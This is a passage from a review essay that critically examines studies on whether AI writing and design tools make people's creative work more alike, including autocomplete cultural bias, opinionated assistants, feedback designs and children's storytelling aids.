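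This study compares whole pools, unlike the tests of Inkspire, HAICo and FocusGen, but the pools are poorly matched. Each novice contributed about ten chairs from one half-hour session, whereas the contest entries were finished products selected for a design competition. One person's ten chairs may be alike whatever tool they use. The statistical test also treated thousands of pairs of chairs as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

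"Fixation" is also a loose term here, because nobody showed the models an example to copy. The narrow output could just reflect common images in the training data and ordinary prompts. Nearly all the participants pasted ChatGPT's wording into Midjourney, and only two edited the prompts it wrote. If many designers work this way, patterns in one model's wording carry over into another model's images with little human input.

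### Evidence that AI can loosen fixation

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes a laboratory experiment with design students and students of other subjects, followed by a field experiment in which professional designers worked on a campaign to promote a low-income region. In both experiments, AI made people's work more creative at the idea stage, which the researchers attribute to reduced fixation.

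These results are compatible with the avatar experiment. Creativity ratings measure what is new in a design, while a fixation score counts what the design shares with one particular example, so an avatar could be rated highly creative and still have a high fixation score. Higher ratings for individual designs also don't show that different designers' work stayed varied.

Skilled designers no longer benefited from AI when they carried out their ideas. In the laboratory, design students with AI took 57% longer at this stage than those without it, and their work was no more creative. Students of other subjects still benefited. The professionals in the field experiment also became less efficient when they turned their ideas into finished designs. In video recordings, skilled designers with AI revised their work more, apparently because its output didn't fit their practised ways of working.

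## Inline autocomplete, cultural defaults and writers' attention, 2024–2026

Autocomplete suggestions appear without the writer requesting them, and anyone who doesn't want them has to ignore them or find the setting that turns them off. A designer who wants an image from Midjourney, by contrast, has to open it and type a prompt. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) point out in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* that Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge both have autocomplete built in and switched on by default.

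When the writer pauses, the software sends the text so far to a language model, along with hidden instructions, and displays the model's continuation in grey. Pressing Tab usually accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type dismisses it.

Those hidden instructions are the main difference between autocomplete and a chatbot. Someone who gets a bland answer from ChatGPT can ask for more local detail. With autocomplete, the writer can steer the model only by typing enough to make the intention clear. Until then, the model suggests what writers in general would be likely to type, which may not suit this writer.

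### Essays from India and the United States

Agarwal and colleagues tested how autocomplete affects writing when its suggestions reflect another culture. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in the same country since birth, and randomly assigned them to write with autocomplete (36 Indians and 29 Americans) or without it (24 and 29). Each person wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, which the researchers included to bring out less visible cultural values.

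The suggestions came from GPT-4o and were at most ten words long. The software requested one whenever the writer paused for 100 milliseconds, and the model took about half a second to respond. The model's instructions named the essay topic but no country. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that adding the line "Give American suggestions" made little difference. With or without it, the model offered Western suggestions until the writer's text supplied an Indian context.

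Participants saw 12,015 suggestions, about 46 per essay or one every four seconds. They accepted 1,476 (12.3%). Nearly 69% of the rejected suggestions vanished within half a second because the writer kept typing, so many probably went unread. Even so, the AI supplied an average of 53% of the text in the Indian essays and 42% in the American ones. The essays were so short that about six accepted suggestions could fill half of one.

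The researchers used OpenAI embeddings to compare essays on the same topic. The table gives the increase in similarity as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Essays compared | Increase in similarity with AI (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Indian with Indian | 0.26 |
| American with American | 0.33 |
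| Indian with American, both using AI | 0.44 |
| Indian with American, only the Indians using AI | 0.22 |
| Indian with American, only the Americans using AI | 0.12 |

Essays became more alike within each country, by a similar amount in both. They also became more alike across the two countries, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. Differences in length probably don't explain this, because essays in all four groups were about equally long. Liu and Shu also reviewed studies that used commercial embeddings like these to compare groups at a single point in time, and judged that none were at risk from the length problem.

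The published p-values, all below 0.001, make these results look more certain than they are. The comparison across countries treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but only 118 people wrote the essays. The pattern is consistent across the comparisons, though, and matches the result of the earlier essay experiment with InstructGPT.

The last two rows of the table are the researchers' evidence that the writing moved towards American styles in particular. Similarity is symmetrical, so a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 can't show who moved towards whom. When only the Ind ​ian writers used AI, their essays moved closer to unaided American writing by 0.22, compared with a move of 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing when only the Americans used it. This difference would be expected if GPT-4o's text resembles American writing more than Indian writing. But the researchers didn't test whether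 0.22 differs reliably from 0.12, and the Indian writers had also taken more text from the AI, which could explain some of the gap. It's safer to say that both groups moved towards the model's usual output, and that Indian writers probably started further from it.

### Content, style and speed

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether national differences had faded by training a simple classifier to predict from an essay's embedding whether the writer was from India or the United States. It was right for 90.6% of the essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, only slightly better than the 55% or so it would have reached by always guessing the larger group.

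The emails are the most interesting case because they contain no favourite dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. The researchers conclude that autocomplete changes how people write as well as what they write about. They may well be right, but the emails also had to explain why the writer needed leave, and typical reasons could differ between the countries. The sample was also small, with only 65 emails written with AI and 53 without.

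Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the reason. A grammar checker found a similar reduction in errors in both countries, and the reduction among Indian writers wasn't statistically significant. Without AI, the Indian essays repeated words more than the American ones, but with AI that difference disappeared. The average Indian essay therefore used a slightly more varied vocabulary, even though the essays as a group became more alike.

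The paper also reports that Americans gained more efficiency from the AI than Indians did, but this advantage appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, an odd measure that lowers the score of anyone who accepts more. Autocomplete cut the average time per piece by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, which is not a significant difference. The finding that Indians had to modify suggestions more often is also weakly supported. Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, a gap that could easily be chance. It looked significant because the test treated 100 random resamplings of the same data as 100 new observations.

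### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

In the logs, the model's defaults are clearest at the start of an essay. For Indian participants, the AI always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food and Christmas first as a festival. The first public figure it suggested was Western in all but one case and never matched the person the participant finally wrote about. The AI sometimes kept suggesting unsuitable names even after the participant had started typing the right one.

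Most people ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked. None of the 24 Indians without AI chose sushi, while three of the 36 with AI did. If three of the 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the AI group about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the suggestion changed anyone's choice. Christmas was about equally common with AI (5 of 36) and without it (3 of 24). Indian public figures were somewhat less common with AI (16 of 36, against 13 of 24), but these numbers are also small. Agarwal and colleagues present these shifts only as a possibility.

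The AI may have had more influence on the descriptions. One participant wrote, without AI, about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, and about honouring cows. A Diwali essay written with AI described gifts, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth", which would also suit Christmas. An unaided essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, mentioned the Malabar style of cooking, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised "rich flavors" and "aromatic" rice.

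Similarly, in Buschek and colleagues' study, a stock phrase replaced a detail about the phone call in emails about job interviews. Nothing in the Diwali essay is wrong, so a writer who checks each suggestion for accuracy will find no reason to reject it. Still, these are selected examples, and the contrast is less clear than the researchers suggest. They say the essays written with AI left out details such as firecrackers, but their own example of such an essay mentions fireworks and *diyas*, the traditional oil lamps.

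The study doesn't show where the similarity came from. The logs recorded which characters came from GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't compare the parts that people had typed themselves. Because around half of each essay came from the same model, the accepted text alone might explain the whole increase, in which case people who rejected every suggestion would be unaffected. But if reading the suggestions also changes what people go on to write, rejecting them would only partly prevent the similarity.

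### An assistant that takes sides

A good way to detect such an influence is to give the suggestions a known slant and look for that slant in people's views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, did this with 1,506 people in the United States. Everyone wrote a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, a third received AI suggestions arguing that it is good, and a third received AI suggestions arguing that it is bad.

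The assistant used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, letter by letter, like a co-writer's typing. The researchers used hidden instructions to set which side the model argued. At first the model tended to side with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In the end, 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended view.

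People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without AI to argue that social media is good, and people whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of the effect, which was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still clear among people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

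Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without AI. The effect was small (*d* = 0.22), and the critical assistant's was about the same size. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with.

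A later pair of experiments, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated this with 2,582 people and other topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This included people who hadn't accepted any suggestions. The result for that subgroup deserves some weight because people who disagreed with the assistant in the earlier experiment accepted less of its text, so one would expect those who accepted nothing to be further from its position than average. The researchers had warned people both before and after the task that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped," one of them, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American.

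As with the slanted restaurant reviews, inline suggestions can shift people in one direction without making a population's writing more alike. The effect on the population depends on how many people receive suggestions that point the same way. If half the population used each assistant, people would move apart, and the pool of posts might become more varied.

### Reactive writing

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, investigated how this influence works. They asked 19 people to write about social media with the same kind of assistant, built on a GPT-3 model and told to take one side. Straight afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking as each suggestion appeared.

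Bhat and colleagues found that people writing with autocomplete often start by judging a suggested sentence. Most theories of writing assume instead that people search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. The researchers call writing that starts from suggestions *reactive writing* and divide it into three steps.

First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention, usually during a pause. Several participants had paused to think. One, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This writer began typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

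The writer then decides whether to accept the suggestion, often by a low standard. Participants accepted sentences because they broadly agreed with them, because the prose was polished, or because nothing in them was wrong. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Two others came to trust the assistant enough to press Tab before reading the whole sentence.

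Finally, the writer makes the idea personal by shortening the sentence or adding an example from their own life. The suggested idea usually remains after this editing, and it can shape the text even when the writer rejects it. One participant who disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media deleted its text and argued against that view, and so wrote about a topic the AI had chosen.

Participants nevertheless felt in control because they could refuse or change any suggestion, though they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered. Feeling in control of a text is also different from feeling that it is one's own. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people felt less ownership of their text when they wrote with suggestions.

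Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. People who watch a replay may also invent reasons for what they did. Three of the 19 mostly found the assistant a nuisance. Bhat and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the same process in 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI, from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

The timing data fit the first step. Writers with AI took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers estimated that the pauses in sessions without AI would have kept suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. Writers probably used the extra 40 seconds or so to read and judge the AI's text.

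To trace the ideas, the researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and staying in touch with family.

| For a given topic | Whole essay | Only words the person typed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words for each suggestion seen | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of mentioning the topic after at least one suggestion | × 3.97 | × 1.65 |

The right-hand column excludes all text people accepted from the AI. The suggestions people saw still predicted what they wrote about, but much less strongly than in the full essay.

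Some of that link must come from writers' words shaping the suggestions. Autocomplete continues the writer's own text, so a person who has just typed a sentence about cyberbullying is likely to get a suggestion about cyberbullying. The analysis adds up words over the whole session, so it also counts words typed before the suggestion appeared. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The random assignment provides stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But that comparison covers whole essays, including accepted suggestions, so it can't isolate the effect on people's own words.

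The researchers also plotted every sentence on a map, with similar sentences close together. Sentences written without AI were spread across the whole map, while those written with each assistant clustered on one side. The researchers interpreted this as a narrower range of topics, but the map doesn't measure that range because maps of this type distort distances. Some narrowing was also inevitable because each assistant had instructions to argue only one side, which an ordinary autocomplete tool doesn't have. Today's tools use far more capable models than GPT-3, and nobody has repeated the analysis with one of them. Their better prose might make people accept suggestions more readily, but they might also understand the draft better and keep their suggestions closer to what the writer already meant.

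Bhat and colleagues suggest that designers show inline completions only when the writer's direction is clear, and put suggestions that could change the topic in a sidebar. Agarwal and colleagues propose asking users for writing samples or a personal profile, so that the model has context before the first sentence. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. None of the three studies tested these remedies.

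### Can people's own text stay varied?

These results and Padmakumar and He's finding that the text people typed themselves stayed as varied as unaided writing can both be true. They seem to conflict, but the two analyses tested for different things.

AI suggestions can influence people's choice of subject even when people keep their own wording. Padmakumar and He counted repeated five-word sequences, a method that would not detect this influence. Suppose that two people reject a suggestion about loneliness. One then writes, "My niece eats lunch alone with her phone," and the other writes, "I had 900 followers and nobody to call." The sentences share no phrase, but a topic analysis like the one by Bhat and colleagues would put them both under loneliness.

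Padmakumar and He's comparison of key points can't rule this out. Without an unaided baseline, it would miss any steering that GPT-3 and InstructGPT had in common.

In the essay experiment, writers could finish a thought before asking for suggestions, while participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw suggestions whether they wanted them or not. If writers adopt the AI's ideas because suggestions interrupt them, suggestions on request should do less of this harm. That is a reasonable guess, but comparing the two experiments can't confirm it because they also differed in their models, tasks and participants.

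Autocomplete suggestions depend on the draft, so they can influence each writer without making different writers' work more alike. The risk of convergence is greatest at the start, when drafts still look the same and everyone gets the same suggestions, such as pizza or sushi. But people are also least likely to accept suggestions then. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, they accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third. Whether early suggestions matter therefore depends largely on whether the ones people read and reject still affect what they write.

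An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to automatic suggestions, suggestions on request or no AI, using the same neutral model for both kinds of suggestion. Researchers would then compare the topics and phrases in only the words people typed themselves with those in equally small samples from the unaided essays.

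## Feedback, requested help and guidance for novices, 2024–2026

Most experiments on AI and creative work have tested suggestions, not feedback, and few have varied only whether help appears automatically or on request. The caption experiment of 2020 came close. It used the same keyboard to show suggestions always, sometimes or never, but no version waited for the writer to ask. Other comparisons change several things at once, because a tool that offers help unasked usually also offers a different kind of help. The evidence on whether the way AI helps people changes the result therefore comes from a handful of studies, only some of which measured diversity.

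### Questions, tips and rewriting

The best controlled comparison is the experiment by Feuerriegel and two colleagues, in which 486 people in the United Kingdom looked for new uses for a car's existing features, such as its cameras or speakers. People in three groups first wrote down their own idea, then got help with it from GPT-4.1. The model rewrote the idea for the first group. It gave the second group three alternative ideas, then three tips for developing the chosen one. It gave the third group facts and analogies, then questions about the idea. A fourth group had an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI. Everyone could edit their idea before submitting it.

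Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The quality score averages both sets of ratings, so it measures more than the originality of each idea.

| Average | Questions | Tips | Rewriting | Ordinary chatbot | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.96 | 2.78 | 3.11 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Distance from the group's other ideas | 0.379 | 0.333 | 0.309 | 0.378 | 0.343 |
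| Ownership (1–7) | 5.71 | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.99 | 6.11 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 60 | 58 | 41 | 50 | 57 |

Rewriting produced the best-rated but least varied ideas. Questions improved quality about two thirds as much, and the resulting ideas were clearly more varied than the rewritten ones (*d* = 0.76). Tips had no statistically significant effect on quality, and the ideas they produced were not significantly more varied than the rewritten ones. The paper's abstract says that both suggestions and questions improve ideas while preserving diversity and ownership, but in this experiment that was true only of questions.

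People who answered the AI's questions felt more ownership than those whose ideas it rewrote, but 0.4 points less than people who worked without AI. The planned tests didn't compare the diversity of any AI group's ideas with that of the unaided group's. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, so the ideas were probably less diverse with rewriting, and more diverse with questions, than without AI.

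The researchers read 20 conversations from each AI group to find out why. In the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without adding anything. Most people who received tips added only small details, often ones already in the model's messages. People who received questions did much more of the thinking. One of them, who had proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned from the model that the cameras also work in low light and infrared, and turned the idea into a system for spotting threats. But a fact helped this person, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the facts and analogies that came with them.

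A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products under £40 for university students, confirmed some of these results. Questions again raised quality, about as much as a single rewrite (*d* = 0.49 and 0.50), and again left ideas more varied than a single rewrite did (*d* = 0.39). Tips still didn't improve quality, but this time the ideas of people who got them were far more varied than the rewritten ones (*d* = 1.04). The researchers suggest that inventing a product makes people think about a real need, so they treat a tip as a starting point instead of simply adopting it.

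The second experiment also had a group in which the model rewrote each person's idea in stages and let them choose among versions. These ideas were about as varied as the question group's, though people felt much less ownership of them (*d* = 1.33). The loss of diversity may therefore come less from using AI-written text than from accepting the only version offered.

Variety alone isn't enough. People using the ordinary chatbot produced ideas as varied as any group's in the first experiment and more varied than the question group's in the second, but their ideas were no better than those produced without help. The researchers suspect that some chatbot users ignored the limits of the task, which would make the pool of ideas more varied but not more useful.

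### Feedback can carry a standard

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared AI-written text with AI comments more directly. Experts and nonexperts wrote advertisements with a language model that either did most of the writing (a "ghostwriter") or commented on their drafts (a "sounding board"). The researchers ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks. Comments improved the nonexperts' advertisements. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse, apparently because people anchored on the model's draft.

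When nonexperts received comments, their advertisements also came closer in meaning to the experts'. An advertiser would welcome that, but it doesn't show whether the novices' advertisements became more like one another. That depends on the experts, because novices can stay varied if the experts write many different kinds of advertisement but will end up sharing a formula if the experts have one. Clicks don't show it either, since a familiar formula may attract plenty of them.

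In the essay study by Kumar and colleagues, comments may also have made people's key points slightly more alike. Revision can reduce variety even without AI, as it did in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where people revised one another's stories and the stories became less varied between the first draft and the second revision.

The content of the feedback probably matters more than its label. If an assistant asks "What happened the last time you tried this?", each writer will answer differently, whereas an instruction to add a counterargument gives every writer the same task.

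Feedback can also show writers how closely a draft follows the AI's suggestions. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote responses that resembled it in wording, structure and sentiment, even apart from any text they copied. The researchers then built an editor that displays this resemblance as the person types. Writers who tried it while thinking aloud used the display to monitor how much they were reusing and to decide when to paraphrase. But paraphrasing keeps the AI's idea in different words, so such a display could teach people to disguise their borrowing.

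### Waiting to be asked

The 2026 studies of automatic and requested help don't settle which is better. When a writer pauses, AToM CoWriter, the story-writing tool by Yoshida and colleagues, guesses what they are doing, such as generating ideas or revising, and chooses up to three of 14 kinds of help. Writers can also press a button for help without writing a prompt. The automatic suggestions are much less intrusive than grey text after the cursor, because the tool shows only a small notification and writers choose when to read them.

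Eleven people wrote stories with this system and with an assistant that needed written prompts. The automatic help seemed to make it easier to explore and express ideas, but its timing and the question of who was in control caused friction. Eleven people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of ownership. The assistants also differed in more than timing, since the automatic one chose the kind of help and the other left that to the writer. In a second study, ten people had automatic help throughout, and the researchers varied only whether the software used typing behaviour to choose what to offer. People were more interested in the suggestions when it did. Neither study isolates the effect of showing help automatically, and the researchers left the question of timing for later work.

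Zhang and colleagues recommend that writing tools wait for a request, because this lets the writer decide when AI enters the text. That is plausible, but every suggestion in their experiment appeared only after a click, so they could not compare requested suggestions with unrequested ones. Their results also give some reason for doubt, since people felt less ownership than when they wrote alone, even though each suggestion was a single sentence of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that they could ignore.

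One task presented the assistant as a "coach" called Emma, and ownership fell almost as much. But clicking "Ask Emma" produced the next sentence, ready to insert, so Emma mostly gave suggestions rather than feedback.

### Effort and ownership

A writer's effort seems to matter for their sense of ownership even when the AI writes every sentence. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people write prompts from which GPT-4.5 generated short stories. In two of the three versions, people who wrote short prompts had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times to submit them. Longer prompts required less of this, and prompts of 150 words required none.

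With either obstacle, people wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories, but they also found the task more frustrating. Everyone used the ordinary version first, so growing familiarity with the task could explain some of the increase. In a second experiment with 30 people, the interface added AI tips on expanding the prompt. Prompts became even longer, but people felt no more ownership, perhaps because some of the extra detail wasn't their idea.

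Which parts of the work writers want to control depends on the kind of writing they do. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers. Writers who care mainly about content, such as academics, wanted to do the planning themselves. Creative writers, who care more about form, wanted control over wording and revision. A novelist may therefore be bothered less by an assistant that proposes a plot than by one that polishes the prose, even though suggested plots probably do more to make different writers' stories alike.

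In the car experiment, chatbot users felt the least ownership of any group, but their ideas were among the most varied. People without AI felt the most ownership, and their ideas were less varied than the chatbot users'. A design that restores writers' pride in their work may be worth having for that reason, but it won't necessarily make their work differ from other people's.

### Suggestions that writers have to rewrite

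Anderson and colleagues had proposed that vaguer answers might leave more for the user to do. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, tested a similar idea with 27 creative writers. Pressing Tab in their editor opened a menu with two kinds of suggestion from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was a fluent continuation of the story. The other combined four unrelated fragments of up to 15 words each: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, a harmless event in the background and a jokey continuation. In a fishing scene, it might add a sudden argument, the smell of the water, a squirrel crossing the grass and a quip, all in one paragraph, which the writer would have to rework before using.

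An earlier version also removed the punctuation and capital letters, but writers in pilot tests found the text too hard to read. In the final version, each fragment was readable and only the combination was awkward.

Writers kept less of the fragments than of the fluent continuations, and considered the fragments more flawed. They used the continuations mainly to keep going and the fragments to find ideas, sometimes deleting all of the AI's words afterwards. The design therefore made people rewrite, as Zhou and Sterman intended. But writers chose between the two kinds of suggestion from the same menu as they went. They may have picked fragments when they wanted an idea and continuations when they wanted a sentence, which would explain part of the difference.

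Low adoption also doesn't show that the stories stayed different from one another, since many writers could delete the same suggested plot turn and then write it in their own words. But the fragments give each writer four directions to choose from at a time, which could make the stories more varied. Comparing finished stories from writers randomly assigned to one kind of suggestion or the other would show which kind leads to more varied stories.

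### Sentences or paragraphs

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) varied how much text an AI suggested to writers. They describe this as *scaffolding*, a term from education for temporary support that lets learners do what they couldn't yet do alone. Each of 131 people wrote three argumentative pieces of at least 250 words, one without suggestions, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. GPT-3 provided up to five suggestions at a time, only on request. Facilitators watched over Zoom to make sure nobody used other AI tools.

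On a seven-point scale, paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.18 points and sentence suggestions lowered it by 0.29. The researchers say only that sentence suggestions brought no significant improvement, though the fall is significant in their own estimates. They think that single sentences interrupt writers without giving them enough to build on. Practice may also have contributed to the difference, since 78 of the 131 participants used sentence suggestions before paragraph suggestions and only 53 used them in the reverse order.

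People who didn't write regularly or had less experience with writing technology gained the most from paragraph suggestions. Writers also felt somewhat less ownership and satisfaction, and Joshi and Vogel note that ownership fell more with paragraphs than with sentences.

The study didn't measure diversity. Its participants wrote on the same ten questions that Padmakumar and He used, so researchers could still compare the essays with one another. Paragraph suggestions would probably make the essays more alike, since a paragraph can introduce a whole argument, but a writer who accepts one paragraph may also request fewer suggestions overall.

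### What happens when AI improves 1,375 student essays

Help for learners is partly meant to make their writing more alike, so it matters which features converge. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* separates several of them. The researchers started with 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college. They sent each essay to GPT-5-mini three times, with a different instruction each time. The first asked the model to improve the essay. The second asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and link the paragraphs more logically. The third invited it to rewrite the essay in its own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, bringing the total to 6,875.

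GPT-5 then scored every essay for quality and five structural features. Students' essays averaged 2.69 out of 6 for quality. The other rows of the table show the change in variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread, compared with the students' originals.

| | "Improve this" | Specific instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (1–6) | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.74 |
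| Links between ideas and paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard templates | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Quality rose under all three instructions, while scores converged on some features and spread out on others. They converged most on the links between ideas, where the weakest third of students started at 2.09 out of 5 and the strongest third at 3.49. After a simple request to improve the essays, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12.

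On both topics, the two vague requests brought scores for depth of argument closer together, while the specific one spread them out. The researchers conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and isn't inherent in it. That holds for depth of argument but is too strong for the links between paragraphs, which converged with every request.

The main limitation is that no student used the AI. Software submitted each essay and took the first answer. Students might reject some changes, rewrite others or ask again, and any of these could keep their essays more distinct. They could also accept every change over several rounds, which could make their essays even more alike. The study measures what one model does to essays, so it is closer to the rewriting condition in the car experiment than to a study of feedback.

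Similar scores also don't mean similar texts, since essays for and against the electoral college could both score 4 for depth of argument. The scoring model may also give about 4 to any text with smooth transitions, in which case some of the convergence comes from how the model scores.

Similarly, the increases in spread don't necessarily mean that the AI drew out differences between students. Essays that the model wrote without any student involvement also varied more in depth of argument than the students' own essays (a standard deviation of 0.35, or 0.37 with specific instructions, compared with 0.27). Most of the students' essays had been about equally shallow, so there was little variation to lose. The specific instructions also called for counterarguments in every essay, a similarity that a depth score doesn't measure.

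Original structures fared worst. The 34 essays that departed most from standard templates fell from an average structure score of 2.86 to 2.05, while the 505 most conventional ones rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Scores selected for being extreme normally move somewhat towards the middle when measured again. But averaging three scorings of every essay should have limited this effect, and a drop of 0.81 is large on a five-point scale.

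### Children's stories

In the next study, the learners did use the AI, and they composed all the prose themselves. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 40 children (30 boys and 10 girls) aged 7 to 12 at a public primary school in China. Each child told one story with an AI system called StoryPrompt and another with a paper storyboard, a sheet with six spaces for drawings and notes. About half used the AI first. Two children didn't finish their storyboard stories, which left 38 pairs of stories.

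In StoryPrompt, children choose a character, three settings and an emotion for each setting, then tell the story in six paragraphs, mostly by speaking. For each paragraph, they pick one of eight keywords from GPT-3.5, four that fit the story closely and four that are more surprising. For a princess reading in a garden, "crown" would be a close fit and "moonlight" a more surprising choice. After each paragraph, an image generator can draw the scene.

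Five experts scored the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity, richness, coherence and narrative structure. They didn't know which stories involved AI, but they knew each child's school year and judged the work against the standard they expected for it. Of the children, 27 scored higher with AI than without it, and 11 scored lower.

The researchers divided the children into thirds by their storyboard scores. The weakest 13 gained 0.81 points on average with AI, with larger gains in creativity (1.29) and richness (1.37). The published averages imply that the middle third gained about 0.3. The strongest 13 lost 0.29 points on average. Their creativity and richness hardly changed, but they lost 0.43 points in coherence and 0.56 in narrative structure. Doshi and Hauser had also found the largest gains among less creative adults, but the most creative writers in their study didn't get worse.

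Fan and colleagues report that the gap between the upper and lower halves shrank by 83.5%, from 1.03 points to 0.17. They rightly warn against attributing this to the AI. Children who have an off day with the storyboard land in the lower half and will probably do better next time with any tool, while those who have a lucky day will probably do worse. Some narrowing would appear even if the children made both stories on paper. The researchers checked that disagreement between raters didn't cause the pattern, but ruling out good and bad days would require a separate earlier story from each child.

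The overall spread of scores is better evidence of a real effect, because good and bad days alone can't shrink it. The variance with AI was less than half the variance with storyboards, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce such a difference about one time in fifty. So the scores probably did converge. But the scores rated how good the stories were, and the study didn't measure whether the stories resembled one another.

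Individual cases suggest several reasons for the gains. One Grade 3 boy accepted every keyword he picked and made up his story around them. His score rose from 1.35 to 3.00, the largest gain in the study. Other children seem to have had ideas already but spent their energy on drawing. A Grade 5 girl who drew elaborate pictures on paper told a story of only 81 Chinese characters, compared with 476 when the software drew for her. Children like her may have benefited from not having to draw, and a voice recorder with no AI might have helped them as much.

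The highest scorer with paper, a girl in Grade 4, dropped from 4.65 to 3.30 and asked, "Can I type my own keywords?!" A boy who had also done well with paper asked for new images 30 times, 22 of them for his last paragraph, and neglected the story. The researchers think the strongest third did worse because support designed for children who need it can obstruct those who don't. These two cases fit that explanation but don't establish it.

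### How much guidance?

One argument for guidance is that the weakest writers gained most in several of these studies. Their work becomes more alike partly because it has fewer faults. A reader who can't follow an essay gets little from its unusual structure, and teachers who explain how to connect paragraphs want the whole class to do it. Guidance can also help people express ideas they already had, as it seems to have done for the children who struggled with their storyboards. On this view, some loss of variety is reasonable if more people can understand the work.

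The opposing case is that the same guidance also reaches people who don't need it. The strongest children told less coherent stories, the most unusual essays moved towards the template, and ghostwriting hurt expert advertisers. Novices may also be the least able to tell good advice from what a model merely tends to suggest, so a shared standard could influence them most. Nor does better work with support show that a novice has learned. Fan and colleagues measured the stories children told on the day, not whether they could later tell better ones on their own, and a student gets no practice at connecting paragraphs when the AI does it.

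This disagreement is partly about values, since people who accept the same results can still differ over whether a distinctive but muddled essay is worth protecting. It is also partly practical, because guidance doesn't have to be permanent or the same for everyone. Fan and colleagues propose adapting support to each child, which might have meant letting the girl in Grade 4 type her own keywords, but nobody has tested this yet. Questions are the most promising general approach, since in both experiments by Feuerriegel and colleagues they improved ideas and left them more varied than a single rewrite did. But those participants were adults developing one short idea each, and a seven-year-old with nothing to say may need a keyword more than a question.

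## Free use of an assistant, rewards for originality and the human role, 2026

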